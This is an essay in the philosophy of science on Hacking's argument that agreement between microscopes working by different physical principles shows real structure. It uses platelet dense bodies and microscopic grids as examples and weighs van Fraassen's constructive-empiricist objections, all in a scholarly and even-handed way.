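# The argument from coincidence: why agreement between different microscopes is taken as evidence, and whether it carries over to neural network interpretability

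## Why was it ever in doubt that microscopes show what is there?

The argument from coincidence is a case made in the philosophy of science for believing what microscopes show. Ian Hacking (1983), in *Microscopes*, a chapter of *Representing and Intervening*, argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence for two instruments that use unrelated physical processes to show the same structure in the same place if that structure came from the instruments and not from the specimen. For much of the microscope's history, people had good reason to suspect that what they saw did come from the instrument. Some philosophers also hold that a person can accept all of modern biology without believing in the things that only microscopes reveal.

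An artifact is a pattern in an instrument's output that comes from the instrument, the preparation or the analysis and not from the thing studied. For example, a lens can add a blue smear around a cell, and staining the cell can form a clot. Hanson's *Patterns of Discovery* (1965) begins with two microbiologists who look at the same slide. One sees a clot of foreign matter left behind by poor staining. The other sees an organ of the cell, a "Golgi body", and points out that fixing and staining is the standard way to find such organs. They cannot settle who is right by looking harder at the clot.

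Scientists use the word "artifact" every day, but the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen found no standard definition of it in the philosophy of science. She and the philosopher Carl Craver then wrote one, which WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result* describes. The first part is causal, and says that an artifact arises when a stray process disrupts the chain of causes that should run from the thing studied to the data. The second part is pragmatic, because which chain is the right one depends on the researcher's question. For example, kidney stones produce a sparkle on a sonogram. An anatomist calls the sparkle an artifact, since nothing in the kidney sparkles, while a medical researcher reads it as a sign that something is scattering the sound. A microscopist usually wants to know the shape and position of something in the specimen, and for that purpose a pattern that comes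 from elsewhere is an artifact.

### Bad lenses and poisonous dyes

In 1800 Xavier Bichat, whom many regard as the founder of histology (the study of tissues), would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. He wrote in his *General Anatomy* that when people observe in obscure conditions, each sees in his own way. Hacking thinks the ban was sensible because microscopes at the time mostly showed artifacts of their own optics.

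A simple light microscope has about eight main defects, or aberrations. Spherical aberration arises because lens makers polish glass by random rubbing, which produces a spherical surface. Rays that pass near the edge of such a lens meet at a different point from rays that pass near its centre, so a point on the specimen appears as a smear. Chromatic aberration arises because glass bends light of different colours by different amounts, which produces a sharp red image on top of a blue blur, or the reverse. Newton had written that nobody could cure chromatic aberration, and few people tried. A doublet of two kinds of glass can cancel it for a chosen pair of colours. John Dollond pirated this idea in 1758, but most microscopes remained poor for another century.

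Into the 1860s, microscopists were still seriously debating whether the globules they saw in living material were really there or were produced by the instrument. The globules were artifacts, but any number of careful observers could have agreed about them because their lenses would all have had similar faults.

Hacking gives chemistry most of the immediate credit for the improvement after 1860. Living matter is mostly transparent, and the new aniline dyes made microbes and much else visible for the first time. But most of these dyes are strong poisons, so a microscopist who uses them is usually looking at a dead and quite possibly damaged cell, and the dye may have created some of the visible structure.

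### Abbe and the physics of the image

In 1873 Ernst Abbe, a physicist who worked with the Zeiss optical firm in Jena, explained why a microscope does not work like a stronger eye. The bright and dark patches in the image do not simply correspond to the parts of the specimen that let through more or less light. People had continued to assume that they did, even as lenses and dyes improved.

Abbe wanted to know what it takes to resolve, or see as separate, the fine parallel lines on a diatom, a tiny ocean organism. When light passes through such lines, part of it goes straight on and part of it bends away in separate beams. This bending is diffraction. For light that arrives head-on, the first diffracted beam leaves at an angle θ such that

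sin θ = λ / d

where λ is the wavelength of the light and d is the distance between the lines. The closer the lines, the wider the angle. Abbe found that the lines appear in the image only if the lens collects at least this first beam together with the direct light.

Green light has a wavelength of about 0.55 micrometres. Lines one micrometre apart send the first beam off at about 33 degrees, which a good lens can catch. For lines half a micrometre apart, the formula would need a sine greater than 1, so in air there is no such beam, and under this lighting no magnification will reveal the lines. Oil-immersion microscopes use a drop of oil between specimen and lens, which shortens the wavelength of the light there and restores the beam, at roughly 47 degrees.

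The image forms when the direct and diffracted waves meet again and interfere. Mathematically, it is a Fourier synthesis, a picture built by adding waves together, so it lacks any detail that only the missing waves carried.

Many microscopists disliked the result. A president of the Royal Microscopical Society concluded that there can be "no comparison between microscopic and macroscopic vision". Gage's *The Microscope*, long the standard American textbook, reprinted his statement for years, but its 1901 edition also reported that many people still favoured the older view that the microscope works like the unaided eye. The passage remained in the book, essentially unchanged, until the 1941 edition.

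If seeing requires the physics of ordinary eyesight, then nobody sees through a serious microscope. Hacking preferred to broaden the idea of seeing. He also warned that the choice of word settles little, since physicists talk of "seeing" particles that a sceptic doubts exist, and talking this way doesn't show that they do.

### What each kind of microscope responds to

Once microscopes no longer have to work by the same physics as eyesight, they can form an image using any property of light that changes when the light meets a specimen. They can also use other kinds of radiation.

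An ordinary transmission microscope sends light through the specimen, and the image depends on how much of it each part absorbs. Transparent cells absorb very little, so they often need to be stained.

A polarizing microscope responds to birefringence, a property of materials that affect light differently depending on the direction in which it vibrates. One filter admits only light vibrating in a single direction, and a second filter, set at right angles, blocks that light, so the field is dark. A birefringent specimen between the filters alters the vibration, so some light gets through. This makes transparent muscle fibres visible without a stain.

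Phase contrast microscopes respond to differences in refractive index, a measure of how much a material slows light. Two parts of a cell may be equally transparent but delay light by different amounts, which the eye cannot detect. The microscope separates the direct waves from the diffracted ones, delays one set by a fixed amount and recombines them. This turns the differences in delay into differences in brightness.

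A fluorescence microscope filters out the light that illuminates the specimen and records only light that the specimen gives off at other wavelengths. This light comes from molecules that glow naturally or from a dye that the microscopist has added, so the picture shows where the glowing molecules are.

Electron microscopes use a beam of electrons instead of light. In the transmission type, parts of the specimen that scatter electrons strongly look dark, and microscopists call them electron-dense. Before anyone had built an electron microscope, people were convinced on theoretical grounds that the beam would fry the specimen almost instantly.

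More exotic designs include the acoustic microscope, which uses very high-frequency sound and responds to density, viscosity and flexibility. E. M. Slayter, in a textbook for biologists that Hacking quotes, describes a microscope image as a map of the interactions between the specimen and the radiation. That description fits all of these instruments better than the idea of a stronger eye. It also means that each can produce its own kind of error. Interference microscopes, like phase contrast instruments, convert differences in refractive index into visible differences, but they also put illusory fringes around objects, which users learn to ignore.

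### Maxwell's continuum and van Fraassen's line

Philosophers had a separate worry about whether a microscope shows physical things at all. Gustav Bergmann wrote in 1943 that through a microscope he saw only a patch of colour moving across the field like a shadow on a wall, and that a shadow is not a physical thing. Grover Maxwell replied in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962) that, by the same reasoning, people wearing spectacles would have to talk about shadows, and someone at a closed window could only infer that it was raining until they opened the window and observed the rain.

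Maxwell arranged the cases in a series: looking through a vacuum, a windowpane, glasses, binoculars, a low-power microscope, and a high-power microscope. He found that any line drawn in this series between observation and theory would be somewhat arbitrary. People draw the line for convenience and move it from one context to the next, and moving it cannot change whether a thing exists.

He also told a story about Jones, a scientist who lived before microscopes and blamed contagious disease on "crobes", creatures too small to see. Jones's disinfectants cut the death rate by 40 per cent in ten years, but philosophers said crobes were a convenient fiction. When the microscope was invented, some of them admitted their mistake, and others maintained that it showed only a shadow or an image.

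Bas van Fraassen rejected the continuum in *The Scientific Image* (1980), where he set out a position he named constructive empiricism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* contrasts it with scientific realism, the view that science aims at a literally true account of the world and that to accept a theory is to believe it true. For van Fraassen, science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, which means, roughly, that their claims about observable things and events are true. To accept a theory is to believe only that it is empirically adequate. He still reads theories literally, so a theory of electrons is true only if there are electrons. But a person can use the theory, work within it and explain things by it without deciding whether electrons exist. He thinks people may believe in electrons, but that doing so goes beyond what science requires.

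The position then depends on what "observable" means. As a rough guide, van Fraassen counts a thing as observable if there are circumstances in which we would perceive it without instruments if it were present to us. The moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut close enough could see them with the naked eye, even though most people need a telescope to see them from Earth. A blood platelet is not observable, because nobody could see one unaided from anywhere. Van Fraassen draws a similar contrast between a jet that leaves a vapour trail and an electron that leaves a track in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of charged particles visible. A person can see the jet by looking ahead of its trail or waiting for it to land, but cannot see the electron.

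This breaks Maxwell's series between binoculars and the microscope. We can open the window to see the rain, and a walker can go up to at least some of the things she saw through binoculars, but we cannot check what a microscope shows with the naked eye. The boundary of the observable is vague, but this does little harm, since a vague word can still have clear cases on either side. Maxwell's point about existence does not count against van Fraassen either, because his distinction between moons and platelets concerns what accepting a theory commits us to believe, not whether they are real.

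The line does depend on human biology, which critics have found hard to accept. Norton (2023), in a draft chapter, *Constructive Empiricism*, observes that migratory birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field. If people acquired that sense, van Fraassen's view would let them believe in the field, even though they may already have learned more about it from compass needles and other methods than they could from a bird's sense. Van Fraassen accepts that what counts as observable would change if we did. He also cares less about exactly where the line falls than his critics sometimes suggest. In *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), he wrote that he would not much mind if readers refused to apply his view to the optical microscope, so long as they applied it to the electron microscope.

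### Does belief have to wait for theory?

Bichat suspected that the lens was making the pattern. A reader who follows van Fraassen may have no such suspicion about a modern instrument and still withhold belief in the platelet. The natural answer to both is that we know how lenses bend light and how electrons pass through tissue, so we can work out which parts of an image to trust. This answer does very little against van Fraassen, because he argues that light itself is unobservable. A theory of the microscope is then one more theory about things whose existence he is content to leave open.

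The appeal also fits the history awkwardly. People rightly believed much of what they saw through microscopes before 1873, although their theory of the instrument was wrong. Hacking adds a case he got from Heinz Post, about the field emission microscope's pictures of large molecules. Scientists first took the pictures to be something like shadows, produced by absorption. They later decided that diffraction produced them, but went on trusting the pictures.

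They may have kept their beliefs out of stubbornness, so their persistence does not show that they were justified. But if they lost the first theory and were no worse off, it is hard to argue that the theory was what justified them. Hacking thinks people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one. He says that hardly any biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist, yet with practice they learn to tell artifacts from structure.

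According to *Confirmation and Artefact Asymmetry* (Thebault and Okasha, 2026), philosophers of experiment usually assume that observations are evidence for a phenomenon only if the apparatus is properly calibrated and the experimenter adequately understands how it works. The paper contrasts this with the case of Galileo, who knew rather little about how his telescope worked or whether it was reliable.

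If users of an instrument can be right to trust it before they understand it, something other than that understanding must justify their trust. Hacking looked for this justification in what microscopists do. They push a glass needle into a cell and watch it go through the wall. They also check whether the small dense bodies in a platelet, or the letters on a tiny metal grid, look the same through instruments that work on almost entirely different physical principles. Can this kind of evidence justify belief in what an instrument shows, or does it also depend on a theory of the instrument?

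## How do Hacking's two arguments work?

Both of Hacking's arguments involve a tiny metal grid with lettered squares, which may be why people often confuse the two. In the argument from coincidence, a microscopist uses the grid as a map to find the same part of a cell twice, while in the argument of the grid, the grid is the specimen. Kusch (2015), in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work*, distinguishes the two arguments and treats Hacking's advice to interfere with specimens as a third consideration.

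### Dots in blood platelets

The example in *Microscopes* comes from Hacking's first experience in a laboratory, where Richard Skaer was his mentor. At low power, an electron microscope shows dots inside platelets, the small bodies that help blood clot. Microscopists called these dots "dense bodies", meaning only that they are electron-dense and show up without any stain. The dots moved and varied in density as cells developed or became diseased, so people guessed that they played an important part in the biology of blood. But the electron microscope might have been producing the dots.

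An obvious test was to look for the same dots by a different physical method. A low-resolution electron microscope has about the same power as a high-resolution light microscope, so both can show the dots at the same scale. The microscopist fixes slices of platelet on the metal grid, photographs them with the electron microscope, and picks out the slices in which the dots form a striking pattern. The microscopist then treats those slices with a fluorescent stain and photographs them again with a fluorescence microscope. To find a piece of cell that lay in the square marked P in one picture, the microscopist looks in square P in the other.

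The two sets of pictures showed the same arrangement of dots in the same places. Skaer had expected to prove that the dense bodies were artifacts, but five minutes after he examined the finished pictures, he knew he was wrong.

Hacking remarks that nobody in a laboratory actually recites an argument at this point, because one look at the pictures settles the matter. Written out, the argument from coincidence is:

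1. Time and again, an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope show the same arrangement of dots in the same part of the same slice.
2. One picture depends on electrons passing through the slice, and the other on a stain giving off light. These processes have virtually nothing in common.
3. If the dots were artifacts of these two processes, nothing would make the two arrangements match.
4. The match would then be a preposterous coincidence.
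5. So the dots are structure in the platelet.

Hacking does not state the third step separately, but the fourth depends on it, and it also explains why the microscopist picks out striking patterns. Suppose a dot could fall in any of a hundred places in a picture. Two pictures with one dot each would match by luck once in a hundred tries, while two pictures with five dots each would match about once in 75 million.

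Those odds hold only if artifacts fall at random and independently in each picture. But both microscopes looked at the same slices, which had already been cut and fixed. If the fixing had produced clumps that stopped electrons and also took up the stain, both pictures would have shown them in the same places, and the agreement would not have been a coincidence. The comparison can therefore rule out the electron microscope as the source of the bodies, but not the earlier preparation of the slices. *Platelet Granule Exocytosis*, a review, reports that the bodies are dense enough to show up in whole, unstained platelets, so slicing and staining can't be producing them.

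The dense bodies do not appear under every technique, but this is a weak objection because each kind of microscope responds to only some properties of a specimen. Still, someone who can choose the technique that gives a match and excuse the rest can easily find agreement. This is less of a worry in Skaer's case because he was hoping for a mismatch. A microscopist also needs some idea of what the instrument responds to in order to decide whether a blank picture should count against the dense bodies. Theory therefore plays a larger part in the argument than Hacking's account of Skaer's five minutes suggests.

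### A grid that people made small

An astronaut could look at the moons of Jupiter, but nobody can shrink to the size of a platelet to look at one. Hacking points out that people do routinely shrink other things, including the grids that hold platelet slices. Someone draws a very large grid in pen and ink, with a letter at the corner of each square. The makers then reduce the drawing photographically and deposit metal on it. The finished grid is a disc barely visible to the naked eye.

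Under almost any kind of microscope, the disc shows the lines and letters that were in the drawing. *Microscopes* draws this conclusion:

1. People draw a large grid, whose lines and letters anyone can see.
2. They shrink it by a reliable and well-understood process that is meant to preserve the layout.
3. A dozen kinds of microscope, using unrelated physical processes, all show the disc with the same layout as the drawing.
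4. If the disc did not have that layout, the shrinking must have turned the grid into something else, and all twelve kinds of microscope must have made that other thing look like the original grid.
5. Nobody can seriously believe this. So the disc has the layout of the drawing, and the microscopes show it correctly.

Hacking says that anyone who still doubted the grid would have to invoke a "malign Cartesian demon of the microscope", a reference to the spirit that Descartes imagined deceiving him about everything.

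This argument also involves a coincidence, but people already know what the grid looks like because they made it, so they can compare each microscope's picture with the drawing. Nobody knew beforehand what a correct picture of a platelet would look like, so Skaer could only compare one microscope with another. If every microscope had a fault that doubled fine lines, the pictures of a platelet would still agree with each other, but the pictures of the grid would not agree with the drawing. A single microscope can also be tested this way, whereas the argument from coincidence needs at least two.

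It is less clear how much the makers know about the finished disc. They can see the drawing, but they need a microscope to see the small letters. Hacking says he knows the manufacturing process is reliable because "we can check the results with the microscope", and van Fraassen replied that this is circular.

The inference from grids to cells also needs defending. A grid is metal with sharp edges, while most living material is soft and transparent. A microscope that shows the letter P correctly could still put a false fringe around part of a cell. Success with the grid is good evidence that a microscope preserves the layout of things of roughly that size and kind, but this evidence weakens the less a specimen resembles a grid.

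In *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, Boaz Miller compares Hacking with Giambattista Vico, an Italian philosopher born in 1668, who held that we know the true principles of a thing insofar as we produce it. Miller has Hacking's views about electrons in mind, but the comparison suits the grid better. Vico thought that people could know only the human world, since God had made the natural one, so by his standard we could know the grid but not the platelet. Miller also reports Martin Carrier's objection that people can often produce an effect reliably without fully understanding how it comes about. In the same way, a factory could make good grids for years without anyone there knowing exactly what the photographic reduction does to the finest lines.

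Larraín (2024), in *Should We Believe in Cells, or Just Remain Agnostic about Them?*, offers a natural counterpart to the shrunken grid. Some egg cells, such as those of frogs, are between one and six millimetres across, so people can see them without instruments. After fertilisation, the egg divides repeatedly until the cells are too small to see. Through a microscope, these small cells look very much like the large ones. Larraín borrows the idea of "ground truth" from William Seager, who took it from remote sensing. People trust an infrared image of a potato field because somebody once went to the field and checked what was there. The visible egg is supposed to provide the same kind of check for images of cells too small to see.

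The egg example avoids part of the difficulty with the grid, because people can watch the first few divisions with the naked eye. However, Larraín's formal argument assumes that if one thing is similar to a second, and the second to a third, then the first is similar to the third, which is false in general. Neighbouring shades on a paint chart look alike, but the shades at the two ends do not. The continuous process of division gives better support, since it would be odd if cells stopped existing at exactly the size where human eyesight fails. Even so, the example provides little evidence about the contents of cells, which nobody sees unaided at any stage.

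### Is this the cosmic accident argument again?

A well-known argument for scientific realism also depends on coincidence. When a theory about unseen things correctly predicts many different phenomena, its success would be an extraordinary coincidence if the theory were false. The best explanation is that the theory is true, so we should believe it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the most famous version in 1975, writing that realism is the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

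This argument faces serious objections. As Miller recounts, Larry Laudan replied in 1981 with a long list of theories that were successful but false. Others reject inference to the best explanation altogether. Hacking also distrusts it, and writes elsewhere in the same book that the ability to explain "carries little warrant of truth". He therefore needs the argument from coincidence to be a different kind of argument, and in *Microscopes* he gives four reasons for thinking it is.

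The cosmic accident argument usually starts from statements in an observational vocabulary and ends with things that only a theoretical vocabulary describes. Hacking says that "dense body" is not a theoretical term, because it just means something that shows up under the electron microscope without preparation. He is right about the term, but the gap that van Fraassen cares about remains. The argument still goes from dots that anyone can see on a photograph to the inside of a platelet, which is invisible to the unaided eye.

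Hacking also denies that he is explaining anything, because it is no "explanation" of the matching dots, in his view, to say that some definite kind of thing, whose nature nobody yet knows, is responsible for them. This is the least convincing of his reasons. Saying that something in the platelet is responsible for both patterns gives their cause, and a cause is an explanation even when people know little about it. A detective who concludes that the same person broke into two houses has explained something without knowing the burglar's name. Hacking also rejects the rival account because it would leave the match as a coincidence, which is how inference to the best explanation normally works. He could instead claim only that the match is far more likely if the dots are in the specimen than if they are not, but he would then have to say what makes the two instruments independent.

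His point that no theory is involved holds up much better. Nobody predicted the dots from a theory of dense bodies, because there was no such theory. Laudan's list of theories that later scientists gave up therefore does little to weaken this point. The two photographs would still have matched even if people had been wrong about everything the dense bodies do in the blood.

Hacking thinks the most important difference between the two arguments may be what each tries to rule out. In the general debate about realism, realists argue against the view that electrons are merely a useful "tool of thought". In the laboratory, microscopists need to rule out that the dense bodies are artifacts, which are physical things with physical causes. They can test for this, and Skaer's test could have shown that the dense bodies were artifacts.

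This difference is real, but it also limits what the argument can do against van Fraassen. The argument is a very good answer to Bichat's suspicion of the lens. But a constructive empiricist can agree that microscopists have good ways to sort artifacts from other patterns, and still decline to say what in the specimen the other patterns correspond to. Van Fraassen's own replies include the suggestion that people may have adjusted the two microscopes until their images agreed.

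### Does Hacking have an argument at all?

By 1984 Putnam had become much less sympathetic to this kind of realism. He reviewed Hacking's book in the London Review of Books and suggested that Hacking may have no argument for scientific realism, only "a psychological observation about what convinces us".

Putnam was responding to the book's best-known passage, which is about electrons, not microscopes. A friend had told Hacking about an experiment to look for free quarks, in which physicists changed the charge on a tiny niobium ball by spraying it with positrons or electrons. Hacking decided that "if you can spray them then they are real". Putnam compares this to Samuel Johnson kicking a stone to refute the philosopher George Berkeley. Berkeley had never doubted that there were stones or that people could kick them. His view was about what stones ultimately are, and kicking one could not refute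 it.

Putnam adds that manipulating something does not determine how we should describe it. A physicist may describe the same experiment as manipulating electromagnetic fields or as manipulating forces that act on matter at a distance, and the experiment's success is not a reason to believe one description over the other.

Some of this also applies to the microscope chapter. *Microscopes* ends with a list of things that convince microscopists, and several of its sentences begin with "We are convinced". Skaer's change of mind is also, strictly speaking, a fact about what Skaer believed. But the argument from coincidence has premises a critic can examine and reject, such as the claim that the two physical processes are unrelated. If those premises are true, they give reason to believe in the dots whether or not anyone finds the photographs persuasive. The objection about descriptions is also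 weaker here, because the argument's conclusion is only that something in the platelet has a certain arrangement. That arrangement would stay the same even if physicists came to describe electrons and light in quite different terms.

Miller agrees that Hacking's case for electrons is hard to pin down and finds five ways to read it. It could be a version of the miracle argument, limited to experimental success. It could be the claim that physicists cannot do their work without treating electrons as real, and so ought to believe in them. It could be the stronger claim that such work would be impossible unless electrons existed. It could be Vico's claim that we know what we make. Or it could be an invitation to look at what happens in the laboratory rather than an argument. Miller thinks the first three readings could support one another, but that neither of the last two fits with the rest.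 The argument from coincidence most resembles the first, since in both we reject an account that relies on luck.

### Needles, enzymes and missing granules

Hacking did not treat agreement between pictures as sufficient evidence on its own. In a part of the chapter headed "Don't just peer: interfere", he argues that people learn to see with a microscope by doing things with it. A philosopher looking through one will not be able to tell a speck of dust from a fruit fly's salivary gland without some practice at dissecting fruit flies.

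His main example is microinjection. The microscopist makes a fine glass needle by hand under the microscope, pushes it through a cell wall, and turns a screw on a plunger large enough to see and hold. Fluid oozes from the tip of the needle inside the cell. A clumsy push bursts the cell. Unlike someone taking another photograph, the microscopist causes the change and knows when and where to expect it. If the cell wall were only a pattern made by the lens, there would be no reason for it to give way just when the needle arrived.

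Larraín describes a case from Chihara and Chihara involving the mite *Histiostoma laboratorium*, which is barely visible to the naked eye and whose legs can be seen only with a microscope. When someone removes the legs under a dissecting microscope, the mite stops moving, and anyone can see this without an instrument.

In a review of the book, Galison (1986) welcomed Hacking's attention to experiment but thought Hacking ranked manipulation too far above other kinds of evidence. In 1932 Carl Anderson photographed the track of a positron as it passed through a lead plate, and dozens of laboratories soon repeated the experiment. Physicists believed in positrons many years before anyone could use them to investigate something else. The dense bodies support Galison's point. Skaer did not move them, inject them or use them for anything, but comparing photographs was enough to change his mind.

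Hacking says that when several different physical systems show the same structure, we have "excellent", though not conclusive, reason to call it real. He compares this to a driver seeing black patches on the road on a hot day. If the patches stay in the same place when seen from several positions, the driver concludes that they are puddles and not a mirage. The driver will occasionally be wrong.

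People also learn very little from a picture until they know something about what it shows. In March 1947, *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph on its cover as the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later said that the title made no sense, given how little anyone then understood about genes. Hacking concludes that microscopy needs biochemistry, and says that agreement between the two convinces microscopists more than the theory of their instruments does.

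Larraín gives an example of how the two arguments fit together. Peroxisomes are small compartments in cells that contain catalase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide. After treatment with certain drugs that affect how cells process fats, many more peroxisomes appear in electron micrographs. When biochemists break open cells given the same kind of treatment and use a centrifuge to separate the parts by size and density, they find more catalase activity in the portion that contains peroxisomes. One method counts shapes and the other measures a chemical reaction, so it is hard to see how a fault in the microscope could affect both.

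Biochemists have also answered the question that Skaer's photographs left open. The dense bodies are now called dense granules. *Platelets and Their Role in Hemostasis and Thrombosis*, a review, reports that they are about 150 nanometres across and that each platelet has three to eight. They look dark under an electron microscope because they contain a lot of calcium and polyphosphate. An ordinary light microscope cannot resolve detail that small, so the fluorescence pictures could show where the granules were but little about their shape. When a platelet becomes active, it releases the granules' contents, which include serotonin, which narrows the blood vessel, and substances that draw in more platelets.

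*Platelet δ-Storage Pool Disease* traces the granules to lysosomes, compartments in which cells break down waste, and reports that the protein complexes that help build the granules are faulty in people with Hermansky–Pudlak syndrome, an inherited disorder. Patients without dense granules allow a test that Skaer did not have. In *Human platelets contain a pool of free zinc in dense granules*, Kahr, Henderson and colleagues (2024) looked for zinc with fluorescent probes and with electron microscopy combined with X-ray analysis, and also studied platelets from patients who lack the granules. All three lines of evidence indicated that the zinc was in the dense granules. If the probes alone had produced the pattern, it should have appeared even in platelets without granules.

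## Can one accept the agreement and still decline to believe in the structure?

A constructive empiricist can accept nearly everything that microscopists report about the dense bodies. He can even agree that the dots are not artifacts, if this means only that the pattern varies with the blood but not with the instrument. But he does not think this obliges anyone to believe in granules that no human could see unaided.

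Hacking and van Fraassen therefore disagree about two things. The first is whether a pattern is an artifact, which working scientists have ways to test. The second is whether evidence can ever oblige someone to believe in an unobservable thing, a question about belief in general that another photograph of a platelet is unlikely to settle. Duncan and Lugg (1988) draw this distinction in *Critical Notice*, a review of *Images of Science*, the 1985 book containing Hacking's essay on microscopes and a reply by van Fraassen. They think van Fraassen can let microscopists separate real structures from artifacts and still ask how reasonable it is to believe in the structures that pass the test.

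In that reply, van Fraassen made two objections to the argument from coincidence and two to the argument of the grid. He did not respond to Hacking's advice to interfere with specimens.

### Did people adjust the microscopes until they agreed?

Van Fraassen suggests that the match between two microscopes may be our own doing. If microscopists had treated the electron microscope as the standard, and had adjusted the fluorescence microscope or its stains until the pictures looked right, the agreement would not be independent evidence that the structure is real.

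Votsis (2025), in *Grounded empiricism*, notes that scientists often calibrate a new instrument by adjusting it until it agrees with an older one over the range in which they trust the older one. An error in the old instrument could therefore pass into the new one. Votsis nevertheless thinks that calibration is too weak to account for the agreement between microscopes. He imagines an instrument that produces concentric circles whatever anyone puts into it. A microscope calibrated against it would probably still not show circles when pointed at a grid.

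The example shows that calibration cannot produce just any picture, but a microscopist who kept only the stain that happened to match could still be misled.

Hacking has a better answer in the details of Skaer's comparison. A microscopist can set the scale and focus once for all the slices, but the dots lie in different places in each slice, so a setting that brought the dots into line in one slice would put them out of line in the next. Calibration could explain why two microscopes agree on a dot's size or sharpness, but it could explain their agreement on position only if Skaer had adjusted each slice's picture separately. He had no motive to do this, because he had expected the pictures to disagree. Choosing a stain because it matched would not explain much either if the stain kept matching in new slices, since a lucky match would probably not repeat.

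A realist has as much reason to worry about calibration as an empiricist does. If Skaer had adjusted each fluorescence picture to match its paired electron micrograph, he should have kept suspecting that the dots were artifacts, whatever he thought about unobservable things.

### Could both microscopes give the same false picture?

Van Fraassen offers another explanation of the match. The same slice went into both microscopes, so if they work in similar ways, we should expect similar pictures. This explanation doesn't require either picture to be a faithful copy of what is in the slice.

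The logic here is correct. Let x be the arrangement inside the slice, and let f and g stand for what the two microscopes do to it. The agreement shows that

f(x) = g(x)

but it does not show that f(x) = x. If both microscopes swapped left and right, their pictures would agree and both would be wrong.

However, anyone who raises this objection already accepts that something about the slice produced the pattern, and this answers Skaer's question of whether the microscopes made it up. The objection leaves open whether the picture gets the arrangement right, and Hacking can reply that the two microscopes are not similar in the way the objection requires. They mainly have in common that each takes neighbouring places in the slice to neighbouring places in the picture, and an instrument that does this preserves most of the arrangement. They could still share a simple distortion such as a reversal,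 but a microscopist can check for that by looking at something large enough to see without an instrument.

An empiricist might retreat further and say that the "input" is only what people can see of the slice, a pale speck on a metal grid. Martin Kusch defends a reading like this, on which talk about correlations between microorganisms and images is shorthand for talk about correlations between visible preparations and visible images. But two slices that look exactly alike to the naked eye can give different patterns of dots, and each pattern reappears under the other microscope. The slices must therefore differ in some way that nobody can see.

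Van Fraassen does not have to accept that last step. He can say only that there is a regularity among pictures: anyone who gets a certain pattern from a slice with one microscope will get it with the other. As Duncan and Lugg describe his view, he distrusts inference to the best explanation and every other kind of argument meant to take us beyond what is observable. This position is coherent, but in taking it he refuses to look for anything behind the regularity and no longer objects to Skaer's reasoning about artifacts.

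### Who checked the shrinking?

Hacking said he knows the microscope shows the grid correctly "because we made the grid to be just that way". Van Fraassen replied that this is the point in dispute. To know that the microscope's picture is correct, we have to know that the photographic reduction kept the layout of the drawing. But part of our evidence that it did is that microscopes show the lines and letters where they should be.

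Votsis finds the reply baffling, because van Fraassen gives no grounds for doubting that the makers succeeded. Duncan and Lugg side with van Fraassen, saying that Hacking assumed without argument that the technique produces microscopic grids. If microscopes were the only evidence for the shrinking, van Fraassen would be right, since the grid could not serve as a separate check on them. Hacking's appeal to a dozen kinds of microscope is reasonable, but it makes the argument of the grid depend on the argument from coincidence.

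Someone could check the early stages of the shrinking without a microscope by reducing a one-metre drawing to ten centimetres and then to one centimetre, and reading the letters by eye each time. Only the last reductions would have to go unchecked.

Diffraction provides a check on the finest lines. By the formula Abbe used, lines a fifth of a millimetre apart, which a person can count by eye, send a spot of green light a little under three millimetres to the side on a wall one metre away. Lines ten micrometres apart send it about 5.5 centimetres to the side, and lines five micrometres apart about 11. Anyone can measure these distances with a ruler. The check relies only on the observation that finer visible lines push the spot further out, so it doesn't require a belief in light waves.

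A commenter on Feser's blog post *Van Fraassen on microscopy* (2026) gave another example. Chip makers design a circuit at a large scale, shrink the design photographically, and get a circuit that works as intended. If the shrinking had scrambled the layout, the circuit would almost certainly have failed when switched on. When a chip does fail, engineers look at it under a microscope and can find where it differs from the design.

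A working chip shows that the connections survived, though perhaps not the exact shapes. Van Fraassen could also say that he is committed only to the device working. But he would then have given up the charge of circularity, because there would be evidence for the shrinking that did not come from microscopes. He would again be declining to believe in what the evidence supports. He also has a separate and stronger point, which Duncan and Lugg endorse, about the scope of the argument. He calls an electron "so unimaginably different from" the little grid that we can learn very little about electrons from success with the grid.

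### Elimination or explanation?

According to van Fraassen, the argument of the grid is an inference to the best explanation, even though Hacking says he does not use such inferences. Hacking prefers a real grid to a deceiving demon, apparently because a real grid is the better explanation.

Votsis tries to rebuild the reasoning so that it avoids this. He lists four things that could be responsible when different instruments agree:

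- the instruments as they were before anyone calibrated them
- the calibration
- the way people prepared the sample
- the sample itself

If we can rule out the first three, the fourth must be responsible. Votsis calls this a simple inference by elimination that doesn't need a notion as obscure as "best explanation".

The argument is valid if the list is complete and the first three sources are ruled out, but ruling them out is difficult. People judge that calibration probably could not have produced so detailed a match, but nobody has proved that it contributed nothing. Several sources might also contribute at once, for instance if a fixative clumped material that was already unevenly spread through the cell. Skaer's comparison could not rule out the preparation as a source, since both microscopes shared it.

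Van Fraassen is therefore right that the argument goes beyond deduction, but that does not make it depend on explanatory virtues such as simplicity or elegance, which he thinks are good reasons to use a theory but not to believe it. A card player who sees the same opponent dealt four aces five times in a row can conclude that something is wrong with the deal without comparing theories for elegance, because five such deals are extremely unlikely if the dealing is fair. Hacking can reason the same way about matching patterns of dots. Van Fraassen has little reason to object to this kind of reasoning, since the theory of belief he hopes for would, as Duncan and Lugg put it, make probability theory "the logic of judgment". He can still refuse to say how likely he thought granules were before he saw the pictures, and in that case the calculation does not determine what he should believe afterwards.

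Seager (1995), in *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, calls van Fraassen's reply "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying", which seems fair. Each objection identifies a real gap in what Hacking wrote, but none gives a microscopist much reason to think that dense bodies are artifacts, or describes what it is like to use a microscope every day without believing in what it shows.

Seager tries to supply the missing account. Van Fraassen used the term "immersion" for working within a theory without believing it, and immersion is usually compared to learning a language. Seager thinks entering a virtual reality is a better comparison, because it covers what scientists do with instruments as well as what they say. A person wearing a headset can reach for a virtual cup, knock it over and be annoyed about the spill without believing there is a cup. In the same way, a microscopist could inject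 fluid into a cell, watch the cell burst, and treat all of this as happening within the picture the theory provides.

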